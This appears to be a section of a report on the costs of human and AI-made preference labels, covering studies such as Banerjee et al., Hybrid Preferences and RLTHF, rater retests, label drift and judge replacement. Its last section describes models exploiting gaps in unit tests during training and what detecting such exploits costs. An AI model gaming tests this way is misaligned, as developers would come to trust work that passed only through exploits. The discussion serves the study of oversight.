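
### What the same money buys in training

Banerjee and colleagues tested how to spend a budget for training data rather than evaluation. They trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on human or AI-made preference pairs, and an AI judge compared the models' outputs with reference answers.

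For $1,000, a developer gets 769 human pairs or about 98,000 AI-made pairs of chatbot answers. Up to that budget, AI-made data matched or beat every human dataset, though its gains mostly levelled off within a few hundred dollars. With $13,000 of human data (10,000 pairs), two of the three models beat the best AI-made result on chatbot answers, but none did on summaries.

An AI judge may be biased towards models trained on another AI's choices. Banerjee and colleagues checked their AI judge against two human annotators on 50 chatbot comparisons. Its choices matched one annotator's 72% of the time and the other's 76%, while the two annotators agreed with each other 80% of the time. These results are reassuring, but 50 comparisons are too few to rule out a moderate bias.

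The worst human dataset, SHP, infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments. All three models performed worse after training on it than before. Votes may have gone to jokes and to comments that were seen early, but the drop may also be partly because Reddit comments read very differently from a chatbot's answers.

Mixing human and AI-made data did not help. At $13,000, every mixture for Llama 3.1 8B on summaries won between 52% and 56% of comparisons, against 59% for human data alone and 72% for the best AI-made data. The evaluation example used human labels to measure and remove the judge's average error, while the mixtures used them only as extra training pairs, so the two results don't conflict.

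### Hybrid Preferences and later routing methods

A more selective approach sends each pair to a human or an AI rater, whichever will help training more. *Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) describes an early version from the Allen Institute for AI. The team collected MultiPref, a dataset of more than 10,000 pairs, each labeled by both crowdworkers and GPT-4. They could then build many versions that used human labels for some pairs and GPT-4's for the rest.

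They trained reward models on such mixtures, scored them on RewardBench, and fitted a quadratic regression to the results. Its inputs were how many of the pairs sent to people had certain features, such as a long prompt or two similar answers. This let them predict a new mixture's score without training a reward model on it, so they simulated many mixtures and kept the one with the highest predicted score.

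The chosen mixture, with about 37% human labels, beat the fully human version of MultiPref. Miranda reports similar patterns on the Helpsteer2, ChatArena and AlpacaFarm datasets. Human labels helped most on prompts with moderate safety concerns or moderate complexity. Miranda suggests that simple cases don't need a person and that the most complex ones may be just as hard for people.

The 37% was measured with GPT-4 and crowdworkers in 2024, and would probably change with a stronger judge. The saving also excludes the set-up, since the team needed both kinds of label for every pair to train the predictor. A developer who did the same would save nothing unless the predictor also worked on later datasets.

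*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) has people label only some of the pairs. GPT-4o first labels all of them, and a reward model is trained on those labels. The method then sorts the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with GPT-4o. It keeps GPT-4o's labels where agreement is strongest, reverses them where disagreement is strongest, and sends people the next most doubtful pairs. The human labels count several times when the reward model is retrained, and the cycle repeats.

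On a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, human labels for 6% of the pairs raised accuracy on held-out labels from 74.7% to 89.6%. A language model trained on the resulting labels beat its starting version in 58.1% of comparisons. The figure was 55.7% when people labelled every pair and 52.5% when they labelled a random 6%. At Banerjee's prices, labelling 100,000 pairs would cost $130,000 with people alone and about $8,800 with this split, excluding the cost of the extra training.

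These accuracy figures are surprisingly high for ordinary raters. Banerjee and colleagues cite 63% agreement between annotators on helpfulness data from the same source. At that rate, even a perfect predictor can match a single rater's choices only about 75% of the time. The labels in the RLTHF test were probably much more consistent, so the 6% may not hold for raters who waver.

*Labels or Preferences?* (2026) randomly assigns items to different kinds of human judgment, using the probabilities that give the most precise estimate for a given budget.

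### Paying for repeats

To learn how unstable its raters are, a developer has to pay for some judgments twice. Spending $100 of the $1,000 budget on 50 repeats reduces the evaluation's precision from the equivalent of 857 human labels to 772. If raters change 20% of the repeated answers, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of changed answers is about 9% to 31%. If every change is a random slip, the corresponding interval for the flip rate is 5% to 19%. Buying 200 repeats narrows the interval for changed answers to 14–26%, but uses 40% of the budget.

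Repeat ratings are a poor way to improve an average. If half the variation in the labels is noise within raters, rating 250 items twice gives an average only as precise as rating 333 different items once. Repeats are useful for deciding things like which flip rate to use in a corrected loss or whether to retrain the raters. A developer could reasonably run one retest for each group of raters and type of task, then repeat it only when the instructions or the group change.

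The same people also have to come back, and about two-thirds of the eligible participants in the kidney study did not complete three sessions. Repeating items within one sitting avoids this problem, but people may remember their first answer.

*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) combines noise in each respondent's own answers, differences between people, and errors in the AI's predictions when deciding which survey questions need more human labels. Collecting more labels per question is the right response to all three if the aim is a precise average. A developer who wants to fix the cause still needs repeated answers from the same people to tell the three apart.

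### Paying again for fresh labels

Preference labels go out of date when people's tastes drift or when the model changes. Lambert stresses that labels work best when collected on answers from the current family of models, because different models tend to answer differently. A developer may therefore need new labels even if raters' tastes stay the same.

In the earlier drift example, 1,000 labels a month kept the typical error at 1.5 percentage points. At $1.30 each, those labels cost $15,600 a year for one question about style. Cutting the error to 0.7 points took ten times as many labels, which cost $156,000 a year.

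Anchor items can show when new labels are worth buying, but a cheap set will miss slow changes. Rating 200 anchors a month costs $260. If different people rate them each time and opinion is near 50/50, the developer can reliably detect only shifts of about ten percentage points or more.

AI judges also have recurring costs. Banerjee and colleagues had to cite an archived price list because the provider had changed its prices and no longer listed the models they used. If a developer has to replace a judge, the errors measured for the old judge no longer apply, and measuring the new judge's errors with 200 new human labels at $2 each would cost $400.

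### Repairing checks after models exploit them

A check costs more to maintain when models optimise harder against it. A unit test with a gap can work for years on code written by people, then fail within one training run. Someone then has to find the exploit, close the gap and decide what to do with a model that has learned the exploit.

In its second coding audit, OpenAI assigned five engineers to each of 286 flagged tasks, for a total of 1,430 reviews. If each review took an hour at $100, the reviews would cost $143,000, or nearly $200 for every task in the benchmark, excluding test repairs. The agent-assisted review probably cost much less, but it classed 49 fewer tasks as broken.

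Reading a sample of the answers that pass is cheaper, but it can miss rare exploits. Suppose a training run produces 100,000 passing solutions and an engineer reads 300 at random and finds no cheating. The developer can be 95% confident that the cheating rate is below 1%, which allows for almost 1,000 rewarded exploits. Reading 300 solutions at ten minutes each takes 50 hours, and the developer needs a new sample after the next run because the model may have found a different exploit.
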